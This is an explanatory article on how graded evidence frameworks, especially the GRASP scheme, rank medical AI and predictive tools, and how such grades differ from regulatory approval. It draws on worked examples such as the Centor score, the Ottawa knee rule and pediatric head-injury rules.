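# Graded Evidence Frameworks for Medical AI and How They Compare with Regulatory Approval

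## What an evidence grade measures and what a regulator decides

Graded evidence frameworks rank medical AI tools by what studies have shown about them. A tool tested only on old records from one hospital ranks low, and one that has measurably improved care in routine use ranks high. Regulatory approval is a public authority's legal decision to let a company sell a product for a stated purpose. A tool can be sold legally with little evidence of benefit, and some well-studied tools never needed a regulator's permission. Grading and approval draw on some of the same studies and are easy to confuse.

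The tools fall into four broad kinds. Risk scores use facts about a patient to estimate what is wrong or what will happen. The LACE index, for example, uses length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits to estimate a patient's chance of dying or returning to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Image readers look for signs of disease in scans. Alerts run in the background of a hospital's record system and warn staff that a patient may be getting worse. Language-model assistants answer clinicians' questions in ordinary prose. The kinds overlap, since an alert is often a risk score with a cut-off, and not all the tools use machine learning. Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019), in *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools*, count everything from hand-applied rules to the most sophisticated algorithms as predictive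 tools.

Medical AI is already widely used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised over 1,600 AI devices, with the most in radiology, according to Mesko (2026), *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Language-model assistants have spread much faster. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said there was still limited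 information on how such use affects patients.

### Three questions and who answers them

Anyone choosing a medical AI tool faces three separate questions: whether it may be sold, whether it works, and whether it will help in their own setting, with their patients and staff.

The regulator decides, yes or no, whether a tool may be sold for a stated purpose. In the United States the regulator is the FDA. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (Crigger, Reinbold and colleagues, 2022), written for the American Medical Association, points out that the FDA's authority covers only tools that meet the legal definition of a medical device. Most AI devices come through the 510(k) route, which is based on similarity to a device already on sale. In the European Union a device needs the CE mark, which shows that it meets the legal requirements for sale.

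Researchers publish studies of whether a tool works, and guideline writers and the experts who assign grades weigh them. No single body decides the answer, which comes in degrees and can change with the next study. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that readers may mistake the word "validated" for a sign of approval for clinical use, when it often means only that someone ran a study labelled as a validation.

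The opposite mistake is to treat certification as proof of benefit. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, describe PHREND, a certified medical device that predicts which drug a patient with multiple sclerosis should switch to. Its developers built it using a German patient registry. A model following the same method gave similar predictions on a large French dataset, but it is not yet clear that patients do better on the drug PHREND proposes. Mansmann and Ön calculate that a trial would need 1,380 patients in each arm and about four years to detect a rise in treatment success from 65% to 70%.

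Each hospital is mostly left to judge for itself whether a tool helps there. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after introduction. The shares that did so for all or most of their models were 71% and 58%. Two-thirds named a dedicated AI committee as accountable, 60% named department leaders, and most named several bodies. These figures are self-reported, come from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered, and don't show how thorough the checks were.

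Outside help with this question covers the hospital's procedures. Under guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, hospitals should validate tools locally before deployment and keep monitoring them (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*). In June 2026 the Commission added a voluntary certificate for hospitals with good AI governance. The certificate does not validate individual products, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

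### Accuracy in numbers

Most studies of medical AI report accuracy, and an example makes the usual measures easier to follow. Suppose a hospital runs an alert for a serious infection on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the infection.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Alert stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The alert flags 40 of the 50 infected patients, a sensitivity of 80%, and stays silent for 855 of the 950 others, a specificity of 90%. Both figures are respectable, but only 40 of the 135 patients it flags are infected, so about seven alarms in ten are false. The percentage of patients classified correctly is even less informative, because the alert classifies 895 correctly (89.5%), while a device that never fired would classify 950 correctly (95%).

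The alarm usually depends on whether a predicted risk passes a cut-off, which somebody has to choose. A lower cut-off might catch 45 of the infected patients but raise 285 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the tool is for. Khalifa and colleagues note that the Ottawa knee rule, a five-item checklist for deciding who can go without an X-ray, needs a sensitivity very close to 100%, because a miss means sending someone home with a fracture. For LACE, which picks out patients who might benefit from extra follow-up, a sensitivity of around 70% is acceptable.

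Discrimination is how well a tool separates patients who have or will have a condition from those who do not, across all cut-offs. The usual measure is the c statistic, also known as the AUC or AUROC. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, so a c statistic of 0.90 would mean that the tool ranks 42,750 of them correctly.

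Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. About 30% of the flagged patients are infected, so if the tool gives them an average risk of 60%, it overstates their risk twofold. The order of the patients, and therefore the c statistic, may be unchanged. A doctor who prescribes a risky drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 50% would then treat many people who should not have had it. Researchers often omit calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, an October 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies.

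### Whose patients the researchers tested it on

All of these figures depend on where the test patients came from. A model tested on the data used to build it will usually look too good, because it has been fitted to chance patterns in those data. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this by repeatedly building models from samples of a large trauma trial. With small samples, the c statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model built on all the data.

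Internal validation tries to correct for this using data from the same source, for instance by building the model on some patients and testing it on the rest. External validation uses patients from a different place, population or time. Published papers do not always label the two correctly. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* notes that splitting one hospital's patients at random is still internal validation, even when researchers describe it as external.

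A model's performance can differ greatly between internal and external testing. In the sepsis review, one model's c statistic dropped from 0.892 in internal testing to 0.782 in external testing, and another's dropped from 0.78 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Other models held steady. No one can tell in advance which models will hold up, and most are never tested externally. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies of large pretrained imaging models.

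Even a tool that keeps its sensitivity and specificity may perform differently elsewhere. If the invented alert were used at a hospital where 10 patients in 1,000 have the infection, it would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be real.

### How an accurate tool can change nothing

At the first hospital, doctors have already begun treating 34 of the 40 correctly flagged patients when the alert fires. For three more, it fires too late for treatment to make a difference. The last three get a timely warning, but the nurse on duty has seen more than two false alarms for every true one and dismisses it. The alert's sensitivity is still 80%, but no patient is better off, and some of the 95 uninfected patients have had needless tests. A prediction improves care only if it changes something. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a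 2026 review of AI in joint replacement, a prediction could change a decision, the degree of uncertainty, the time spent or the patient's understanding, or it could prevent an error.

Evidence schemes therefore cover more than accuracy. Usability is how well the intended users can do the intended task with the tool, and researchers may study it by asking clinicians to think aloud while they work. Potential effect is the benefit or harm that researchers estimate before routine use, by modelling or small pilots. In one model, for example, CHALICE, a head-injury rule for children, reduced head CT scans by 20%, assuming doctors applied it to every eligible child. Post-implementation impact is the change in care, cost or safety that researchers measure once a tool is in routine use. A trial of the Ottawa knee rule with 3,907 patients found fewer X-rays, shorter waits and lower costs, with no missed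 fractures.

Most of those gains are in efficiency. There is much less evidence on patient-centred outcomes, which are results that patients themselves experience, such as death, serious illness, disability or quality of life.

The Centor score, which estimates whether a sore throat is due to streptococcal bacteria, is a real example of how much accuracy and impact can differ. Every external validation that Khalifa and colleagues found was favourable, and so was a usability study. The hope was that doctors using the score would prescribe fewer antibiotics. One Canadian randomised trial found a 22% reduction, but four other studies, three of them randomised, found no reduction. The direction of evidence, meaning whether the studies at a given level reach positive, negative or mixed conclusions, is therefore positive for accuracy and mixed for impact. On balance, Khalifa and colleagues judged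 that the evidence did not support a benefit in practice.

### Three families of scheme

Schemes for ordering tools come in three families. The word "level" turns up in all of them, which invites confusion.

An evidence grade ranks a tool by the evaluation it has already had. Khalifa and colleagues devised a grading scheme called GRASP, in which a grader looks up the published studies and assigns the tool a letter and a number.

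A required-evidence tier instead starts with a tool's purpose and risk and states what evidence the tool ought to have. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum sorts software into categories I to IV by how much its output matters to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Under the Forum's guidance, as Crigger and colleagues describe it, negligible-risk software may need only a sound scientific basis and correct processing of its inputs, while high-risk software also needs data on clinical performance. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments and technologies to use, also has required-evidence tiers. Regulators' support for such schemes can change. The FDA withdrew its own guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on January 7, 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

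A readiness ladder is an ordered list of stages from first development to routine use. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) uses one with four phases. FORM covers literature reviews and proofs of concept, and BUILD covers pilots, usability work and external validation. LAUNCH covers randomised trials and the studies that regulators require, and MAINTAIN covers surveillance of the tool in use.

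The hypothetical alert could, without contradiction, be in a high tier because it guides urgent treatment, have a low grade because nobody has measured its effect on care, and be at the BUILD phase. But a hospital that heard only "top tier" might well think it was buying a proven product.

### Three meanings of "alternative to approval"

Proposals to use graded evidence as an alternative to approval can mean quite different things.

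The most radical option is replacement, where the grade alone would determine whether a company may sell the tool. The highest grades depend on effects in routine use, which normally comes after sale. A replacement scheme would therefore have to allow tools to be sold on a lower grade, and somebody would need the legal power to remove them if later studies had disappointing results.

A more modest proposal is for the regulator to keep deciding whether a device can be sold, while hospitals, insurers or guideline writers also ask for graded evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argues that clearance alone should no longer define readiness. Of 1,357 AI devices with FDA clearance or approval, the review could link 34 to registered prospective trials and only 3 to an evaluation of patient-centred outcomes. The search may have missed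 studies that were unregistered or didn't name the device, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result.

The third meaning is coverage of tools that device law does not reach. In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* offers a rule of thumb that software is probably exempt if it uses the usual facts in a patient's record, suggests options without dictating one, and lets the clinician see and judge how it reached them. Tools for patients and caregivers generally remain devices, according to CITI Program, a provider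 of research training. An exempt tool has no FDA decision for a grade to replace or add to, so the grade may be the only outside judgement a hospital can get.

In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind language-model assistants. The paper suggested assessing their competence in a way loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. Comments were due by October 19. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority for everything the paper describes.

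## How the GRASP framework grades a tool

GRASP, short for Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools, gives each tool a code such as C1 or A2. The letter stands for the stage that evaluation has reached, and the number for the level of evidence at that stage. Each code comes with a report that lists the studies, their results and the reasons for the grade.

Researchers who know how to appraise evidence do the grading, and guideline writers and senior clinicians use the results to choose between tools. According to *Developing an evidence-based framework for grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools*, the doctoral thesis behind the method, clinicians should not have to grade tools themselves.

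The grader finds the published studies of a tool, sorts them into phases, ranks them within each phase, and judges whether the findings at each level are favourable. The tool's grade is the highest level at which the evidence is favourable, or mixed but favourable on balance, so a randomised trial with an unfavourable result does not raise the grade.

### Two older schemes behind it

The letters come from Friedman and Wyatt, whose approach to evaluating medical software became an international standard. They divided evaluation into phases before, during and after a system's introduction. In GRASP, evaluators assess whether a tool is possible in phase C, practicable in phase B and desirable in phase A.

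The numbers in phase A come from GRADE, a system that guideline writers around the world use to rate the evidence behind their recommendations. GRADE raters start with the type of study, ranking randomised trials highest. They then mark the evidence down if the studies have serious limitations, have inconsistent results, address a slightly different question, give imprecise estimates or show signs of selective reporting. Khalifa and colleagues kept the ordering by type of study but, for simplicity, left out the detailed criteria for marking down and put effect sizes and possible biases in the report instead. The number after the A therefore depends mainly on the type of study and much less on its quality.

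Khalifa and colleagues built GRASP because existing schemes each covered only part of the evidence. TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, and CHARMS, a checklist for reviewing such studies, cover only predictive performance. GRADE covers effects on care, and none of the three grades a tool as a whole.

### Finding the studies

Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019) tried the method on five tools in *Developing an Evidence-Based Framework for Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools*, the July preprint of their October paper. They started with all 426 calculators on MDCalc, a medical reference website, and removed those that had nothing to do with individual patients or only applied a fixed formula. They then picked five at random from the remaining 107.

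For each tool, the researchers looked up the original paper, every study that cited it or mentioned the tool or its developers, and the studies linked to those by citation. After discarding irrelevant studies, they had 56 in addition to the seven original papers. They also recorded each tool's intended purpose, users, patients and outcome, which a grader needs to judge whether a study tested the tool for its intended use.

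The search covers only published work. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones, so the grades are probably too high.

### The levels

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| A1 | At least one good-quality experiment on the tool's impact in routine use, randomised or not |
| A2 | Observational studies of impact, such as before-and-after comparisons |
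| A3 | Only subjective or descriptive evidence of impact, such as an expert panel's report |
| B1 to B3 | Studies of usability, potential effect or both (the definitions changed in 2019) |
| C1 | External validation on more than one dataset |
| C2 | External validation on one dataset |
| C3 | Internal validation only |
| C0 | Internal validation that is insufficient or insufficiently reported |

In phase C, the grade depends on how many external datasets a tool has been tested on. One earns C2, and two or more earn C1. Repeat evaluations on the same data don't add to the count. Khalifa and Gallego (2019), in *Grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools for paediatric head injury*, graded 14 rules for deciding which injured children need a head scan. The developers of one of them, the Palchak rule, published a second evaluation six years after the first, but it used the same dataset.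 Khalifa and Gallego therefore counted it as internal validation and gave the rule C2, based on its single external study.

One of the six experts who reviewed the first draft of GRASP suggested adding C0, so that users could distinguish tools with a poor or poorly reported internal validation from tools that nobody had evaluated. Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019), in *Validating and Updating GRASP*, then widened the definition to include tools with no internal validation at all, which largely defeats that purpose. Six of the 14 head-injury rules got C0. Three got it because their developers followed sound methods but didn't report the validation clearly. The other three got it because their developers couldn't find signs and symptoms that predicted the scan results well enough to make a usable rule.

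In phase A, the impact can be on efficiency, safety or patients' health, and any one is enough. A tool that saves money can therefore get the same A1 grade as one that saves lives, so the updated report template has room for a label showing the type of impact, as in "Grade A2 - Efficiency".

### Two versions of phase B

In the July preprint and the October 2019 paper, phase B has two levels, with usability (B1) above potential effect (B2). In the updated version, phase B has three levels, and potential effect ranks above usability.

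| Favourable evidence in phase B | Original grade | Updated grade |
|---|---|---|
| Usability and potential effect | B1 | B1 |
| Potential effect only | B2 | B2 |
| Usability only | B1 | B3 |

The change came out of a survey that Khalifa and colleagues ran in October and November 2018. They invited 882 researchers who had published on predictive tools or decision support, and 81 gave valid answers. Asked whether usability should rank above potential effect, the respondents gave an average score of 2.97 out of 5, which is close to neutral. In written comments, however, 43 of them wanted potential effect to rank higher. They argued that a tool with no prospect of improving care is useless even if it is pleasant to use, while a clumsy tool with real promise is still worth having. Some also pointed out that studies of usability and potential effect happen before a tool is introduced, so Khalifa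 and colleagues renamed phase B from "during implementation" to "planning for implementation".

The order of publication makes the two versions easy to mix up. Khalifa and Gallego were already using the new levels in June 2019, four months before the main paper appeared in a journal with the old ones. *Evaluating the Impact of the Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools Framework* (Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego Luxan, 2020), which reports a trial of GRASP with clinicians, also uses the new levels. Anyone who sees a B1 grade needs to check which version the grader used. For example, the Centor score is B1 in the main paper and B3 in the update, because its only favourable evidence in phase B is about usability.

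The 2020 paper also describes phase B as prospective work in small pilots, which is narrower than how Khalifa and Gallego had applied it. They gave CHALICE, one of the head-injury rules, a B2 based on cost-effectiveness studies.

### Judging the direction of the evidence

The grader next classifies each study's conclusion as positive, equivocal or negative. A positive conclusion means the tool performed well and did better than any alternative the study compared it with. An equivocal conclusion means the tool's accuracy or usability was acceptable but no better than the alternative's, or the tool had no beneficial effect. A negative conclusion means the tool performed poorly, did worse than the alternative or made care worse.

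The evidence at a level is positive if all the conclusions there are positive, negative if none are, and mixed otherwise. Oddly, a tool that only matched its rivals in every comparison would have negative evidence, even though a hospital might be perfectly happy with it.

Mixed evidence needs a further decision, and the July preprint sets out how Khalifa and colleagues make it. The grader assesses every study on two points. One is how closely the study matches the tool's original specification, including its task, outcome, users, setting and patients. The other is the quality of the study, which covers sample size, data collection, methods and the credibility of the institution or authors. The studies then fall into three classes:

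| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Class A | Class B |
| Poor match | Class B | Class C |

One Class A study outweighs any number of studies in Classes B and C. If studies in the same class disagree, the grader follows the larger group. If the groups are equal in size, the grader looks at the other classes and then, if the tie remains, at the actual results.

Khalifa and Gallego used this protocol for three of the head-injury rules. Two 2010 cost-effectiveness studies of CHALICE predicted that it would lead to more head scans, while four later ones concluded that it would safely reduce them. Khalifa and Gallego judged the evidence favourable. PECARN, the highest-graded of the 14 rules, had three observational studies of impact. Two found fewer scans with no loss of safety, and the third found that some of the rule's risk factors played little part in doctors' decisions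 to scan. Khalifa and Gallego again sided with the majority and gave PECARN an A2. For the NEXUS II rule, three external validations were favourable and one, of a modified version, was not. They judged that evidence favourable too and gave the rule a C1.

Giving priority to studies that match the tool's purpose makes sense, since a failure in patients the tool wasn't meant for is weak evidence about how it works in those it was. The other parts of the protocol are easier to criticise. An institution's credibility is a matter of opinion, and using it as a mark of quality favours well-known research groups. Counting studies is also crude. Suppose a large trial and two small ones all estimate the same benefit, but only the large one has enough patients to rule out chance. If all three ended up in the same class, the count would be two to one against the tool, even though their estimates agree.

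In the update, every study also gets a label of strong, medium or weak evidence, based on the same two points. The label isn't part of the grade, but it helps users choose between tools with the same grade.

### Why the results are not pooled

Medical researchers often use meta-analysis to combine the results of several studies into one average. Khalifa and colleagues rejected this for GRASP because the studies of a tool differ too much in design, outcomes and patients. They also argue that a single figure would be hard to interpret, since a sensitivity that is adequate for LACE would be dangerous for the Ottawa knee rule. They describe combining the studies' conclusions as "the only available option which adds some value".

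They concede that this makes the direction of evidence partly subjective, because it depends on how each study's researchers interpreted their own results. For example, all the validations of the Centor score counted as positive, yet the sensitivities that Khalifa and colleagues list range from 49% to 92%. They put the acceptable sensitivity for this tool at around 70%. The lowest sensitivity came with a specificity of 82%, so the researchers may have had good reason to be satisfied. Still, a user who sees only "positive" would not know how widely the results varied.

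### The five published grades

| Tool | Purpose | Studies of impact | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE index | Predict death or readmission within 30 days | None | C1 |
| Centor score | Estimate the chance of a streptococcal throat infection | Five, unfavourable on balance | B1 |
| Wells' criteria | Estimate the chance of a blood clot in the lungs | One, favourable | A2 |
| Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) | Detect hospital patients who are getting worse | Four, favourable on balance | A2 |
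| Ottawa knee rule | Decide who can go without an X-ray | Two, favourable | A1 |

Khalifa and colleagues warn against reading the grades in the last column as a ranking. They call the grade a code, "not an ordinal quantity". In their example, a user might reasonably prefer an A2 tool that improved safety in two observational studies to an A1 tool that reduced costs in one experiment. The warning is sensible, but hard to reconcile with a scheme that assigns each tool its "highest" level.

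**LACE.** Two large Canadian studies, one of 26,045 patients and the other of 59,652, found that LACE predicted readmission better than earlier tools that the US government's health insurance agency had endorsed. Four other studies were less favourable. LACE performed poorly in two of them, one of 507 older patients in the United Kingdom and one of 253 patients with heart failure in the United States. In the other two, it performed well but not as well as the researchers' own models. Khalifa and colleagues discounted the two poor results because the samples were small and came from narrower groups of patients than LACE was designed for. Nobody had published anything on usability, potential effect or impact, so the grade was C1.

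The argument about sample size is stronger than the one about patients, because one of the two favourable studies, judging by its title, was also about people who had been in hospital with heart failure. The grade also gives little indication of how good LACE is. LACE's c statistic was 0.68 (0.5 is chance) in the original study. The preprint's performance table includes a c statistic of 0.56 from another study, which isn't among those listed in support of the grade.

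The external validations of Wells' criteria were all favourable, and so was a usability study in an emergency department. The A2 grade comes from one before-and-after study at a teaching hospital in South Africa. After the hospital introduced the criteria, the share of lung scans that counted as an efficient use of the scanner rose from 17.4% to 30.7%, and the rest counted as inappropriate. The improvement is substantial, but the study covered only one hospital and had no comparison group, so something else that changed there could have caused it.

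MEWS gives points for abnormal blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and alertness. Most external validations were favourable, although one study found that it predicted deaths poorly in patients with sepsis. Four before-and-after studies examined its impact. The first, from 2003, found no improvement in safety among acute medical admissions. A Belgian study found that serious adverse events after discharge from intensive care fell from 5.7% to 3.5%, and an Australian one found that staff recorded vital signs much more often. In an eight-year British study, cardiac arrest calls fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, and the share of patients admitted to intensive care fell from 3% to 2%.

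Khalifa and colleagues judged this evidence favourable on balance and gave MEWS an A2, but their protocol could also have supported a lower grade. The developers of MEWS first validated it on medical admissions, the same type of patient as in the unfavourable 2003 study. The Belgian and Australian studies were about patients before or after a stay in intensive care. If a grader put the 2003 study in Class A and the other three in Class B, the 2003 study would prevail and MEWS would drop to C1, because nobody had studied its usability or potential effect. The published justification for the grade doesn't give the class of any of the four studies.

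A systematic review pooled six validation studies of the Ottawa knee rule, with 4,249 adults, and found a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 48.6%. The rule's A1 grade comes from two non-randomised controlled studies of its impact. Both measured efficiency by comparing hospitals that introduced the rule with hospitals that didn't, before and after its introduction. In one, the share of patients with knee injuries who were sent for an X-ray fell from 77.6% to 57.1%, and the saving was a little over $30 per patient.

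These studies included comparison hospitals, which makes them more convincing than the study behind Wells' criteria. They are still weaker than a randomised trial because the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Some respondents to the 2018 survey wanted separate sub-levels for randomised and non-randomised experiments. Under the update, the report notes the difference, but both kinds still count as A1.

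### The Centor score in full

The Centor score gives one point for each of four signs: pus on the tonsils, swollen and tender glands at the front of the neck, a history of fever, and no cough. Its developers used data from adults at an urban emergency department. According to *Diagnostic Methods, Clinical Guidelines, and Antibiotic Treatment for Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, 56% of the patients with all four signs had a positive throat culture, compared with 2.5% of those with none. Most sore throats are viral and don't respond to antibiotics, so people hoped the score would reduce prescribing.

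The tool earned a C1 because it had been externally validated on several datasets, always with favourable conclusions. A usability study then raised its grade to B1. In that study, ten primary care clinicians thought aloud while using a version built into electronic records, and eight tried it in near-live simulations. They found it useful and easy to use.

Khalifa and colleagues found five studies of impact, of which only one, a Canadian randomised trial, showed a fall in antibiotic prescribing. McIsaac was first author of that trial and of one of the unfavourable studies, both published in 1998. The title of another unfavourable study, from 1995, begins "You can lead a horse to water" and suggests that improving doctors' knowledge of probabilities may not affect their decisions.

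The grader starts at the top of the scale. The evidence at A1 is mixed and unfavourable on balance, so the score can't receive that grade. No evidence supports A2 or A3. The next level down with favourable evidence is usability, so the final grade is B1.

Another sore-throat score with an equally good usability study and no impact studies would also be graded B1. A hospital that wants to reduce antibiotic use should see these two tools very differently. The untested one might work, whereas several studies have tested the Centor score's impact and most found no benefit. The grade alone doesn't show this difference, but the full GRASP report does, with a symbol for unfavourable evidence at A1.

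A tool could keep its B1 even if it made care worse in every trial, because unfavourable evidence stops a tool from rising to a level but doesn't take away a lower level it has already reached. The rule also doesn't require favourable evidence at the levels below, so a tool could in principle fail external validation and still get a B for usability.

Later research gives little reason to doubt the five studies. *Influence of a guideline or an additional rapid strep test* reports a randomised trial in German general practices, in which actively introducing a guideline that recommended the Centor score or McIsaac's modified version did not reduce antibiotic prescribing. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 46% of the patients, although only 15% had the relevant bacteria. Some doctors in the comparison group may already have been using the scores, which would have made any benefit harder to detect.

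One possible explanation is that doctors don't use the score as intended. *Management of sore throat in Danish general practices* covers 172 family doctors who used the Centor score or a modified version. Most of them used it incorrectly. For example, nearly a third ran a rapid test for streptococci on patients who were fairly well and scored only 0 or 1, and prescribed antibiotics if the test was positive.

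The score may also be less accurate than the original C1 evidence suggested. *Diagnostic accuracy of Fever-PAIN and Centor criteria for bacterial throat infection* cites a meta-analysis that found a c statistic of 0.69 and poor calibration. *P13 Systematic review assessing the impact of using McIsaac and Centor scores* covered 14 accuracy studies and rated the risk of bias as high in six and unclear in eight. None of this would change the grade, because the B comes from the usability study.

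### Simple scores and machine learning

All five worked examples are simple scores or checklists that a nurse or doctor can work out by hand. LACE has four inputs and the Ottawa rule has five. They are also old by the standards of medical AI. The newest, LACE, dates from 2010, and the Centor score dates from 1981, so researchers have had decades to test it. GRASP is also meant for machine-learning tools, but these examples don't show how well it grades them.

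Khalifa and colleagues published three sets of grades in 2019, covering 21 different tools. Only one is presented as machine learning, a 2016 model by Taylor and colleagues that predicts which emergency patients with sepsis will die in hospital. In *Validating and Updating GRASP*, Khalifa and colleagues gave it a C3, meaning it had internal validation only. The grade was easy to assign because there was so little evidence.

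Machine-learning tools already in use would raise the harder question of how long a grade lasts. The Ottawa rule consists of the same five questions everywhere, so studies from different hospitals and years all concern the same tool. But developers can retrain a machine-learning model on new data, and hospitals can adapt it to their own patients. Khalifa and colleagues hold that adapting an algorithm to local conditions produces a new version, which needs evaluating again. If graders applied that strictly, a model with an A1 grade could lose it at the next update. Graders would need a way to decide how much a model can change before the old studies stop counting, and GRASP doesn't provide one.

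## How consistent and useful GRASP grades are

A grading scheme should give a tool the same grade whoever applies it, and the grade should help people choose between tools. Khalifa and colleagues, who built GRASP, tested it themselves on both counts after asking outside experts whether its criteria made sense.

### The expert survey

The 81 experts who answered the 2018 survey rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

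| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Graders should consider evidence on predictive performance | 4.87 |
| Graders should consider evidence on impact | 4.78 |
| Graders should consider evidence on usability | 4.68 |
| Graders should consider evidence on potential effect | 4.61 |
| Several external validations rank above one, and one above internal validation only | 4.44 |
| The overall direction of evidence can be positive, negative or mixed | 4.26 |
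| Experiments on impact rank above observational studies, and those above subjective ones | 4.16 |
| Usability ranks above potential effect | 2.97 |

The overall average was 4.35, which Khalifa and colleagues interpret as strong agreement. The four highest scores all went to statements about what a grader should consider, and probably few researchers in this field would argue that usability should be ignored. The experts were less sure how to rank the evidence, which matters more because the ranking produces the grade.

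Only 9.2% of the people invited gave valid answers, and about half of those came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Khalifa and colleagues say a Delphi process, in which experts answer in successive rounds until they converge, was not feasible. The survey is decent evidence that the criteria look reasonable to specialists, but it could not show whether the resulting grades are right.

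### Two graders and eight tools

To test consistency, Khalifa and colleagues trained two experienced researchers for four hours each. The researchers then separately graded eight tools using the updated levels. The two agreed on the grades of six tools, and all six grades matched those Khalifa and colleagues had assigned.

The other two were the Centor score (B2 from one grader, B3 from the other) and the Ottawa knee rule (A1 and A2). The first grader evidently thought that someone had shown a favourable potential effect for the Centor score, and the second did not. The Ottawa rule's impact studies had comparison groups but no randomisation, so the second grader may have treated them as observational. The graders were only one level apart on both tools, but A1 is supposed to be for experiments and A2 for observational studies, which is the main distinction in phase A.

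Khalifa and colleagues reported the agreement between the two researchers as a Spearman rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. This statistic measures whether two people put the tools in the same order. If one researcher had graded every tool one level lower than the other did, the correlation would still have been 1, even though they had not agreed on any grade. Khalifa and colleagues chose it because they regard the grades as ordinal, which seems inconsistent with their statement elsewhere that a grade is not an ordinal quantity.

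The graders agreed on six of the eight tools (75%). Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, is about 0.71 when calculated from the published grades. That is respectable, but eight tools is a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement runs from about 35% to 97%.

The test also left out the search for evidence, which is a large part of the job. Khalifa and colleagues gave both graders a list of all the published evidence on each tool, with the full text of every study. Someone grading a tool from scratch could miss a trial and assign a different letter grade. So the result is that trained people usually classify studies the same way when they are given the same ones.

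### Fourteen rules for head injuries in children

Khalifa and Gallego graded 14 rules that do the same job, which makes the grades easier to compare. PECARN got the highest grade, A2, followed by CHALICE with B2. CATCH and NEXUS II got C1, and the Palchak rule got C2. Three rules got C3 and six got C0. None of the 14 had a usability study, and Khalifa and Gallego found no published evaluation of nine of them after their initial development.

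The accuracy figures in this table come from the rules' development studies.

| Rule | Grade | Sensitivity | Specificity | Children in development study | Later studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN | A2 | 97% | 59% | 42,412 | 23 |
| CHALICE | B2 | 98% | 86% | 22,772 | 13 |
| CATCH | C1 | 98% | 50% | 3,866 | 11 |
| NEXUS II | C1 | 99% | 15% | 1,666 | 4 |
| Palchak | C2 | 100% | 46% | 2,043 | 2 |
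| Da Dalt | C0 | 100% | 87% | 3,806 | 0 |

The grades closely follow the number of later studies and have no clear relation to accuracy. On these figures, NEXUS II would flag 85 of every 100 children without a significant injury. The Da Dalt rule would flag 13 and miss no significant injuries, yet its grade, C0, is much lower. This is defensible because the Da Dalt figures may overstate the rule's accuracy. Its developers did not clearly report an internal validation, and nobody has published a test of the rule on other children. A hospital should therefore read C0 as meaning that the rule's accuracy in other children is unknown, not that the rule is bad.

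Khalifa and Gallego also found that higher grades correlated with more citations, more authors, a more prestigious journal and backing from a dedicated research programme. The PECARN paper, for example, had 32 authors and appeared in the *Lancet*. Khalifa and Gallego conclude that good development studies, experienced researchers and proper funding make tools succeed. This is plausible, since a rule built on 42,412 children is less likely to reflect chance patterns than one built on 97, like the Buchanich rule. However, well-funded groups can also afford more studies of their tools and attract more attention from others, and more studies make a higher grade possible. The correlation between grades and the number of studies is partly built into the method, because a tool needs at least two external datasets to get a C1.

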